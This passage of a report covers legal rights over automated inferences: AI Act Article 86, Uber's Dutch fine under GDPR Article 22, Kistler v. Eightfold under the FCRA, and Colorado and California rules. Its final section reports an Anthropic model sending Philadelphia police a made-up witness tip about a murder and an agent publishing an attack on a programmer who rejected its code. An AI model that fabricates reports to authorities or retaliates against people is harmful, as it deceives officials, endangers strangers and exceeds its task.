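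### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to know about, correct and delete them than they have over other personal data. They blame the Court's case law, including *YS* and *Nowak*. As they read it, data protection law lets people check what goes into an evaluation, but people who want to challenge the evaluation itself must use other laws, such as those on immigration or examinations. They wrote before *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, which strengthened the right to know how an evaluation was made but did less for people who think the evaluation is wrong.

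Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing them, an organisation would have to justify three things, which in the tenancy case would work out roughly as follows:

1. *Why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference.* The letting agency could easily defend reading salaries from payslips. It would struggle to defend using maternity pay to work out who has a baby.
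2. *Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision.* The agency would have to say why a recent change of job matters if the applicant's pay has stayed the same.
3. *Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.* It would have to test how often two employers' names on a set of payslips really mean a new job, and how often tenants with new jobs fall behind on the rent.

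People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. They would need that second stage even if the first worked well. If two names meant a new job in 95 of every 100 files, the agency might reasonably call the inference reliable, even though that inference would be wrong about the other five applicants.

Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to fit with the Court's case law and would compete with trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The concern about expression is understandable, because a lender's view of a borrower is a kind of opinion, and few people would want a general duty to justify opinions in advance. Limiting the duty to high-risk inferences addresses much of that concern. Deciding which inferences are acceptable is harder, because reasonable people disagree about whether a lender may draw conclusions from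 someone's postcode, and statistics alone cannot settle the question.

Legislators can settle some of these disagreements by writing rules for particular data or inferences, and EU law has adopted parts of the idea this way. Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety uses. It has also banned systems that use biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. A 2023 directive on consumer credit bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess creditworthiness. It also lets borrowers who were assessed automatically request a review of the assessment as well as the loan decision. The AI Act's rules on data quality and accuracy for high-risk systems overlap with the third justification, but companies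 will mainly have to satisfy regulators, not the person an inference concerns. These laws do not create a general right to have an unreasonable inference withdrawn.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person subject to it believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

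Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 86 doesn't cover systems under the entry on critical infrastructure. The list doesn't mention tenancies, though a letting agent's software might fall under the entry on creditworthiness.

Unlike Article 15(1)(h), Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a bank employee reads an AI system's assessment, thinks about it and then refuses a loan, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not apply, but Article 86 could. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

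The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard should also govern Article 86. Part of its case is that the two laws use the same wording, which is only roughly true. The GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's stronger argument is that both laws require explanations so that people can use their other rights. Under either wording, an operator would have trouble denying that "unstable income" was a main element of a refusal based on it. BEUC also wants guidelines that encourage companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, because Article 86 helps only those who know to ask.

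It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's timetable as the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 86 still has the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules include Article 6, which makes these systems "high-risk". A company could therefore argue that no system meets the description in Article 86 until then.

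One answer to that argument is that the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused a loan. The text supports either reading, so until a court rules on it, the GDPR is the safer basis for anyone who can use it. Older systems may also remain exempt for longer, because the regulation lets a high-risk system already on the market before the new rules apply continue without additional obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

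### An agent that forms its premise as it works

All these rules fit a credit agency better than they fit the AI agent in the tenancy case. If no member of staff took part in the decision and a court considers the loss of a flat serious enough for Article 22, the applicant can demand the explanation that CK was owed.

A credit agency can describe its formula once for everyone. The letting agency might try the same approach and reply that its agent "reads applicants' documents and assesses whether their income is stable". That wouldn't help this applicant, because it would be true of every applicant. The Court's phrase "actually applied" and its insistence that people understand which of their data a company used both suggest that the agency must explain what the agent did with her file. The fullest of the four notices in the tenancy case would probably meet that standard in two sentences.

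Forwarding the whole reasoning text probably would not satisfy the Court, because several pages of a model's working are much like the step-by-step description it rejected. The agency could ask the model for a summary instead, but the summary would have to include the premise the agent relied on, and a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the outcome. The applicant could not tell whether the stated reason was the real one, and the agency might not be able to either.

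Her rights also depend on what the agency stored. If the agent saved "unstable income" in a database, she can ask to see the entry, as CK could ask for her profile. If the agent sent that conclusion to a landlord who relied heavily on it, the conclusion might itself be a decision under *SCHUFA*. But if the premise appeared only in reasoning text that the agency has since deleted, she has no entry to request. The agency would still owe her an explanation and would presumably be breaking the law by failing to give one, but a court ruling would not recover the premise. Running the agent again on the same payslips would not reliably recover it either, because the agent might refuse her for a different reason the second time.

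An organisation can justify inferences in advance, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, only if it knows which ones its system will draw, and the letting agency did not. The agency could approve a list of premises and have the agent ask staff or the applicant before relying on any other premise. That would have caught the mistake about the renamed employer, provided that "changed jobs" was not on the list.

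## Uber's automatic driver suspensions and the right to human review

CK had a right to an explanation because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions. The article's main purpose is to keep a person involved in decisions that matter. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching it, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers from working, with no human involved, on suspicion of fraud or because of low passenger ratings.

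### The complaint and the fine

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, so the drivers waited about six years for this decision. Uber suspended drivers temporarily when it suspected fraud, and could suspend them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

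Uber has appealed. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it told the Associated Press that the Dutch regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now get human review and a chance to appeal. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped, but the two sides disagree about what happened before. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. The regulator says that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" does this, which would concede that it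 once did, but the words may be the reporter's paraphrase.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published its own total, so the number of drivers affected is still unclear. In any case, the AP based the fine on Uber's turnover. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

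None of this money compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them.

### "This driver is committing fraud"

In Sterling's two examples, Uber's systems concluded that drivers had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. Both conclusions are claims about motive, which GPS traces don't record.

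Suppose a driver's usual 9 km trip to the airport is 13 km one Tuesday because the police have closed a bridge. The recorded distance is correct, but to conclude that the driver committed fraud, the software has to infer that the detour was unnecessary and that he took it for the money. The bridge closure disproves the first inference and removes the basis for the second. The driver can easily prove the closure, provided he knows that the accusation is about that trip.

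The AP found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The best evidence of what Uber did tell them comes from an earlier Amsterdam court case, described in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had sent four drivers messages saying that it had deactivated their accounts for fraudulent activities and that the decision was final. Only one message described the behaviour. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that, in a linked case, Uber accused six drivers of fraud or other conduct that could hurt the company, its customers or anyone else.

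So these drivers learned the conclusion but, with one exception, not the premises or the evidence. An honest driver can't answer an accusation this broad, because he might have several hundred trips to choose from and would not know whether to explain a route, a cancellation or something else.

When a driver is suspended for low ratings, the average on file may be correct, so he has to dispute what it shows. Passengers sometimes mark drivers down for traffic or for having an accent. He would need to see individual reviews to argue that this happened to him, and even then his main objection may be to a rule that ends someone's work over an average.

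### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out:

1. *There is a decision.* Uber's software suspended an account, which is more than scoring or flagging it.
2. *It rests solely on automated processing.* The CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's suspensions.
3. *It has legal or similarly significant effects.* A suspended driver can't earn through Uber.

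The third condition is probably easiest to dispute for very short suspensions, because an hour offline on a quiet morning costs a driver much less than a whole weekend offline. However, the AP treated temporary suspensions as significant too.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The contract exception applies only if the decision is necessary, which is a stricter test than convenience. Uber could say that it needs to stop fraud quickly to run its contracts with drivers and passengers, but a member of staff could have looked at the suspicious trips before the software blocked the account. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

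A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still, at least, let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The driver delayed by the closed bridge would use all three rights by reaching a member of staff, explaining the closure and asking for his account back. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

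The article grants a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that it protects only people who object. European data protection authorities instead read it as a prohibition. This matters a great deal to people who never hear of the premise, because a company can violate a prohibition even if nobody complains.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

A company can avoid the prohibition by having a person take part in the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal guide, notes that many systems supplement human judgment and so appear to fall outside the prohibition. But the authorities' guidelines say that the person's involvement must be more than "a token review", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

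In the case of the four drivers, Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules and flagged suspects to a risk team in Kraków. Two employees then had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Uber's internal protocols told them to consider facts beyond the software's information. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, and Uber said the ruling confirmed that its processes had "meaningful human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

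On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and a rival, Ola. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, 2023, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer). Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do.

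The court reached the opposite result for the remaining driver because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible. Under this judgment, companies have to show what the reviewer did, not just provide a protocol describing what the reviewer was supposed to do. An interview is good evidence because it can bring out facts that the software didn't have. It does not prove that the decision was right, and the court did not find that it was.

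A reviewer with real authority may still follow the software too readily, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The paper bases this on *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice considered how heavily a lender relied on a credit score.

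The court ordered an explanation for three of the drivers but not for the fourth, who had been interviewed, because the decision about him was not solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final choice. He prefers the broader approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which had granted an explanation in such a case. His criticism seems right for unstated inferences, since a driver needs to know about the supposed detour whether software or a person relied on it.

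For solely automated decisions, the court required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", and rejected a blanket claim of trade secrecy. The companies also had to explain the decisions fully enough for drivers to understand the reasons. This second requirement is more useful than disclosing aggregate weights, because learning that route length generally counts heavily would not help a driver identify the closed bridge as relevant.

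Uber responded by again describing its human review, which the court had dismissed as symbolic. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the case, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, factors or logic behind the accusations. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day. By then, more than two and a half years after the first ruling, the two drivers still did not know why the software had accused them.

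### Britain's new rule and the Commission's proposal

Some of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in the United Kingdom, where the law has since changed. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the three exceptions. The old restriction still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

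*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists the four safeguards that Article 22C requires in return. The company must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22 itself requires only the last three, because the EU puts its duties to inform people in other articles. A British driver could therefore no longer object simply because software had suspended him. He would have to show that Uber had told him too little, or had failed to give him a proper hearing afterwards.

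A decision counts as solely automated in Britain if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can define what that means. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* say that the reform is ambiguous and encourages companies to add a token human reviewer. Companies do have that incentive, because they do not have to provide the four safeguards if the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. But a company willing to provide the safeguards no longer has reason to pretend that a human decided.

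The European Commission has proposed a more modest change in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. Companies could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would weaken the obvious reply to Uber's argument that automation was necessary. But people would keep the rights to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision. By October 2026 the proposal had not replaced the existing article, which Rijo still described as the law in force.

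### What the reviewer can see

All these versions of the rule rely on human review to catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 explicitly let people request human intervention after a decision is made. Whether that helps depends on what information the reviewer can see.

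Suppose the reviewer's screen shows only "suspected fraud: unnecessary detour" for both the driver who went round the closed bridge and a driver who was cheating. The reviewer can't tell the two cases apart, so they can only confirm both suspensions or lift both. Zhao and colleagues' bound on agents that cannot see a difference between two situations also applies to people. Adding a second reviewer, as Uber did, doesn't help if both reviewers see only that line.

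A map of the trip would be better, since the reviewer could check whether there was a detour, but it still might not show that the bridge was closed. To learn that, someone would have to consult the road authority or ask the driver a specific question. A driver who is asked "Do you have anything to say about the fraud?" will probably just deny it, while one who is asked "Why did you go through the town centre on Tuesday evening?" will mention the closed bridge.

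A useful reviewer needs to see the system's premise and the evidence for it, and needs the power to reverse the action. The legal guide to the GDPR suggests that an insurer could satisfy a customer's interests with a phone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider. But if neither of them can see why the system set her terms, the call is unlikely to change them. In the case of the humanities grants, the acting chairman could see that some of ChatGPT's rationales were weak, but he had no power to keep the grants.

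AI agents could make human review better or worse. An agent can collect the trip data, the map and the driver's messages into one file, which would save a reviewer a lot of work. But it can also write "the driver took a 4 km detour with no operational reason", which states a disputed claim as fact. A busy reviewer may well assume the agent had ruled out any such reason, when it had only found none in the data it had.

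Even a well-informed review may come too late. If Uber's software suspends the driver on Tuesday evening and a reviewer learns of the bridge on Friday, the driver gets his account back but has lost three days' fares. He also has to know that he can ask for a review. In research that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

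## Eightfold's applicant scores and American rights to see and dispute a profile

The United States has no general counterpart to the European right to contest an automated decision. Two rejected job applicants are trying to use a 1970 federal law on credit reports to get something similar. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court on 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that a company whose software scores applicants is legally much like a credit bureau, and must let people see and correct what it reports about them. Colorado and California have written similar rights into their own laws, and new rules in both states apply from 1 January 2027.

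### What the software allegedly infers

Eightfold sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) pieces together how the software works, mostly from Eightfold's marketing, an engineer's blog post and a patent. The software gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

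A language model first compares the applicant's experience with the job description to find similar work under different titles. The software then calculates more specific features, including how much her skills overlap with the job's, how well her recent and predicted future job titles fit the job, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and people who have done the job well. Another feature is "hireability", the likelihood that she would join a company like this one. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines the features into the score, and the employer gets a ranked list.

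Some of these features are themselves inferences. An applicant who has spent ten years at charities might lose points because the model predicts that she wouldn't join a bank, even though she has just applied to one.

The suit also alleges that Eightfold's profiles describe people with labels such as "team player" and "introvert" and rank their "quality of education", according to Allwork.Space (2026). The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which says that the company's data may include inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Because that line closely follows the definition of personal information in California's privacy law, a definition that many companies copy into their policies, it suggests only that Eightfold may hold such inferences, not that it ever estimated Kistler's intelligence.

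The complaint doesn't include either woman's score, and neither seems to know hers. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 and received an automated rejection two days later. The complaint offers no direct evidence that a low score caused the rejections, and the plaintiffs could hardly supply any, since the employers and Eightfold hold the records. "And they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026).

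Eightfold disputes the allegations. According to LegalReader, an Eightfold spokesperson told Reuters that the company's data come from candidates or its customers, and that it does not scrape social media.

### What the 1970 Act would give an applicant

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies to "consumer reports", which include reports on someone's character or personal characteristics that an employer uses in deciding whether to hire them. When Congress debated the act, one company held files on 45 million people, with details of their drinking and marriages gathered largely from their neighbours. The Senate's report on the bill said that people who did not know about such a file had no chance to tell their "side of the story".

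If a Match Score is a consumer report, an applicant would have these protections:

1. *Disclosure.* Before obtaining the report, the employer must tell her about it in a separate document and get her written permission. She learns that a report will exist, but not what it will conclude.
2. *A copy before the decision.* An employer that intends to reject her even partly because of the report must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The Act does not specify how long it must then wait, though many employers allow about five working days.
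3. *A dispute.* She can tell the company that produced the report that something in it is inaccurate or incomplete. This costs her nothing.
4. *A reinvestigation.* The company usually has 30 days to check the disputed item. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If she still disagrees with the outcome, she can add a short statement to her file.

The second step is the most valuable because it comes while the job is still open. No one in the European cases was told the premise about them before the decision. But the third and fourth steps involve the company that produced the report, which cannot hire her. The Act also doesn't require the employer to keep the job open for 30 days or to reconsider her once the report is corrected.

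The plaintiffs say they received neither the disclosure nor the copy. Their claims against Eightfold concern an earlier safeguard. Before a reporting company gives an employer any reports, it must make the employer certify that it will follow these steps. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that any inference about them was wrong. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without proof of a loss. The plaintiffs also seek an order to stop the practices, but they do not ask PayPal or Microsoft, which are not defendants, to reconsider their applications.

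Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests the Eightfold suit could be the first to use the Act against an AI hiring tool. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes the better-known *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit that does not depend on whether applicants can see what the software concluded about them.

### Eightfold's defence

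In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use. Its defence is essentially that it sells a more capable version of a spreadsheet that a recruiter might use to rank applicants by formula. Nobody would call the maker of that spreadsheet a credit bureau, even though the formula evaluates people and a low result can lose someone a job.

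On this account, an applicant sends her details to an employer, the employer sets the requirements, and the software returns a result to that employer, so no outside firm has compiled a file on her and sold it. An Eightfold document quoted in the complaint gives this some support. It describes the score as a match to a particular job's requirements, not a stand-alone score for the candidate. The same person could get 4 for one job and 1.5 for another, whereas a credit bureau keeps one file on her that it supplies to different lenders.

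Jon Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, develops the argument in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026). He thinks courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He writes that an AI tool produces an assessment only when someone activates it, so its developer doesn't choose whom to assess or decide how to use the result. If developers were still considered to be "furnishing" reports, he argues, any company that built an AI tool would be responsible for everything its customers generated with it. He thinks legislatures, not courts, should create any new duties.

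The wording of the Act offers other defences. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's bulletin, points to an exemption for information that comes solely from "transactions or experiences" between a person and the company reporting on them. It also notes that a company counts as a reporting agency only if it assembles or evaluates information for the purpose of supplying reports. *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) is a helpful precedent too. In it, a federal court in California threw out a claim that LinkedIn's search for possible references produced consumer reports. That search gave employers the names of people who had worked at the same companies as an applicant, but it did not rate the applicant.

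The plaintiffs' best reply is that the Act covers companies that assemble *or evaluate* information for others, and Eightfold advertises that it rates applicants for employers. They also allege that it adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and keeps applicants' data to evaluate them for other jobs later. A spreadsheet maker does neither, so if the allegations are true, the answer to Polenberg's first question probably favours the plaintiffs. His warning about all developers also seems overstated, since a court could rule against a company that gathers data on applicants without its ruling applying to one that only supplies a model.

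Lawyers who advise companies give the claim some chance of success. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the more a tool infers a person's qualities, rather than organising facts such as dates of employment, the stronger the case for calling its output a consumer report. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that the Act has long covered reports containing opinions, but says a court might see the software as part of the employer's own decision-making if most of the data came from the employer.

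The plaintiffs also cite *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that the Act often governs scores employers obtain from third parties. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. A judge may still find its reasoning persuasive, but it no longer represents the bureau's position.

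The case has moved to a federal court in Northern California, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as undecided on 1 October. A ruling on the motion would not establish what Eightfold did, because at this stage a judge generally assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. A win for the plaintiffs would only let them go on to seek evidence.

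Even if Eightfold lost on its main argument, the Act would leave a large gap. An employer that builds its own AI agent and runs it on applicants' CVs involves no outside reporting company. The agent could infer "unlikely to stay" about the same applicant from the same CV, and she would have no right under the Act to see or dispute that inference.

### Disputing a prediction

Suppose a background check wrongly lists a theft conviction. The applicant disputes it, and the company checks the court records, finds that the conviction belongs to someone with a similar name, and deletes it. Even the gossip that worried Congress had a source, so an investigator could go back and ask the neighbour.

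A score of 2 out of 5 has no such source. The company could run the model again on the same data and get 2 again, but this would show only that the model had produced the score, not whether the applicant would do the job well. A rejected applicant, like a refused borrower, gets no chance to prove the score wrong.

The rule that a company must delete disputed information it cannot verify is hard to apply to predictions. If "verify" means showing that a prediction is true, no company could do so in time, and every applicant could erase a low score by disputing it. If it means showing that the model produced the score, the company could keep almost every score. A court would probably look for a standard in between, such as whether the inputs were right and the method reasonable, but the Act's dispute procedure offers little guidance on how to judge a method.

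Some errors in scores are easier to check. The credit bureau Equifax faced a class action over credit scores that it had allegedly miscalculated, and argued that it could reasonably read the Act's accuracy requirement as not covering scores. Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* reports that the judge let the claim proceed and distinguished it from earlier cases about scores that were correctly reported but misleading. Someone can prove a miscalculation because the score differs from what the company's own formula should have produced. The charity worker may have no such mistake to prove, because the formula may have worked as its designers intended.

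She may not be entitled to see the prediction. People can ask a reporting company for the information in their file, but the Act excludes "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" from that right. This exclusion doesn't apply to the copy of the report that an employer must send her before rejecting her, so that copy would be her best chance of seeing the score. But it would show only what the employer had received, and a "2" without an explanation would be little more useful than the letting agency's notice that gave an applicant's income as the reason.

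Timing is also a problem. Bhaumik's rejection came within two days. If recruiters never open the applications at the bottom of a list, there may be no moment when anyone decides to reject those people, and so no obvious time to send them a copy. The complaint tries to deal with this by treating a low ranking as an adverse action in itself.

### Colorado's choice between categories and grounds

Colorado's approach applies whether or not a software company resembles a credit bureau. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor. Legislators postponed the Act before it took effect, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027.

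The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing and loans. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such technology. If the outcome is adverse, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it, and to explain how to ask for more information. The applicant can have factually incorrect personal data corrected and ask for meaningful human review, though the employer must provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it themselves.

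The phrase "materially influences" is useful to people facing unstated inferences because the law would still cover a decision if a recruiter only glanced at a ranking before rejecting someone. Under the GDPR, by contrast, human involvement can put a decision outside the scope of Article 22.

But the law leaves room for argument about how much the description must contain, and this became the subject of a dispute over the attorney general's rules in autumn 2026. One option is to name the categories of data that the technology used. The other is to name the grounds for the decision. For the charity worker, the difference would look like this:

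- *Categories:* "Our software considered your employment history, skills and education."
- *Grounds:* "Our software predicted that you were unlikely to join a company like ours, because your last three employers were charities."

The first notice would also be true of an applicant who got the job. After reading it, the rejected applicant might check her CV for mistakes, but she would find none. She would learn from the second notice what to contest, and could reply in one sentence that she wants to move into banking.

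Employers have reason to prefer categories, which let them write one notice for everyone, reveal less about how their software works, and avoid giving a reason that turns out to be wrong. Giving the right reason is difficult with complex models, because the stated reasons may not match what drove the result. That difficulty is also a reason for employers to find out what their software relies on before using it to reject people.

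The right to correction covers facts such as an employment date, but not a prediction such as "unlikely to join a company like ours," which the employer can't check against a record. To get that prediction changed, the applicant would depend on the human reviewer, who may not see it.

### California's right to see an inference

California has the clearest American statement that people have a right to see inferences about themselves. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to know what personal information a business holds about them. In a March 2022 opinion, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that this right covers the business's own inferences if it uses them to build a profile of the person, even if it drew them from public records that the law does not otherwise cover.

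Under the opinion, a business can keep its algorithm secret, but to withhold an inference the algorithm produced as a trade secret, it has to show that the inference itself is one. An attorney general's opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give it considerable weight.

Since 2023 the CCPA has covered job applicants as well as customers. Kistler and Bhaumik both live in California, so they could ask PayPal and Microsoft for any inferences in their profiles without waiting for the lawsuit. The complaint mentions no such request. Whether one succeeded would depend partly on what the employers and Eightfold had stored. An applicant who has never heard of Eightfold may also not think to ask.

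People who can see an inference about themselves may still be unable to get it removed. Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information, but the business may weigh the evidence and conclude that a prediction is accurate. The right to deletion covers information the business collected *from* a person, which arguably excludes what it inferred.

Regulations from the state's privacy agency add rights over automated decisions. Businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people beforehand that they use the technology for such decisions. On request, they must explain the logic well enough for the person to understand how the system processed her information, what it produced and how the business used the result.

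These rights apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person reviews the score along with other relevant information, knows how to interpret it, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list would find it hard to meet that standard.

The regulations also let people opt out of automated decisions, but a business can refuse if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. "Hireability" probably does not measure ability to do a job, because it predicts whether someone would accept one.

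### The same applicant under each law

Suppose the charity worker's profile also contains a factual mistake, a date from an old web page suggesting she has been out of work since 2021. Her score is 2, and the employer rejects her.

| Law | What she would learn | What she could correct | Who would reconsider her |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA, if the score is a consumer report | Before the rejection, whatever report the employer received, perhaps only the score | The date; the prediction only with difficulty | Nobody has to |
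| Colorado, from 2027 | After the rejection, that software influenced it, plus either the categories of data or the grounds | The date | A human, where commercially reasonable |
| California, from 2027 | On request, the stored prediction, plus an explanation of the logic if the decision was automated | The date; the prediction if she can persuade the employer that it is inaccurate | A human, unless an exception applies or she can opt out instead |

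She would probably learn the most under California's law, but only if she asked. Under Colorado's law she would get a notice without asking, and if the final rules require that notice to give grounds, it could be more useful to most people than California's broader right. Both state laws can require the employer to tell her in advance that it uses such software, but only the federal Act would require the employer to show her the report itself before rejecting her.

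A California applicant might not be able to combine her rights under the CCPA and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), because the CCPA exempts personal information that a reporting agency handles under the FCRA. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, Eightfold could therefore argue that its reports on Californians fall under the FCRA instead of the CCPA. If that argument succeeded, applicants would lose the CCPA right to see inferences in those reports, and the FCRA excludes "predictors" from the files they can ask to see.

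## A false police tip and other agent actions that affect strangers

AI agents can affect people who have never dealt with whoever runs the agent and who, unlike a job applicant who has never heard of Eightfold, haven't applied for anything. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Five months earlier, an agent with an anonymous operator published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

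### A witness who did not exist

Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, for "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through the page's form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, around the time of the killing.

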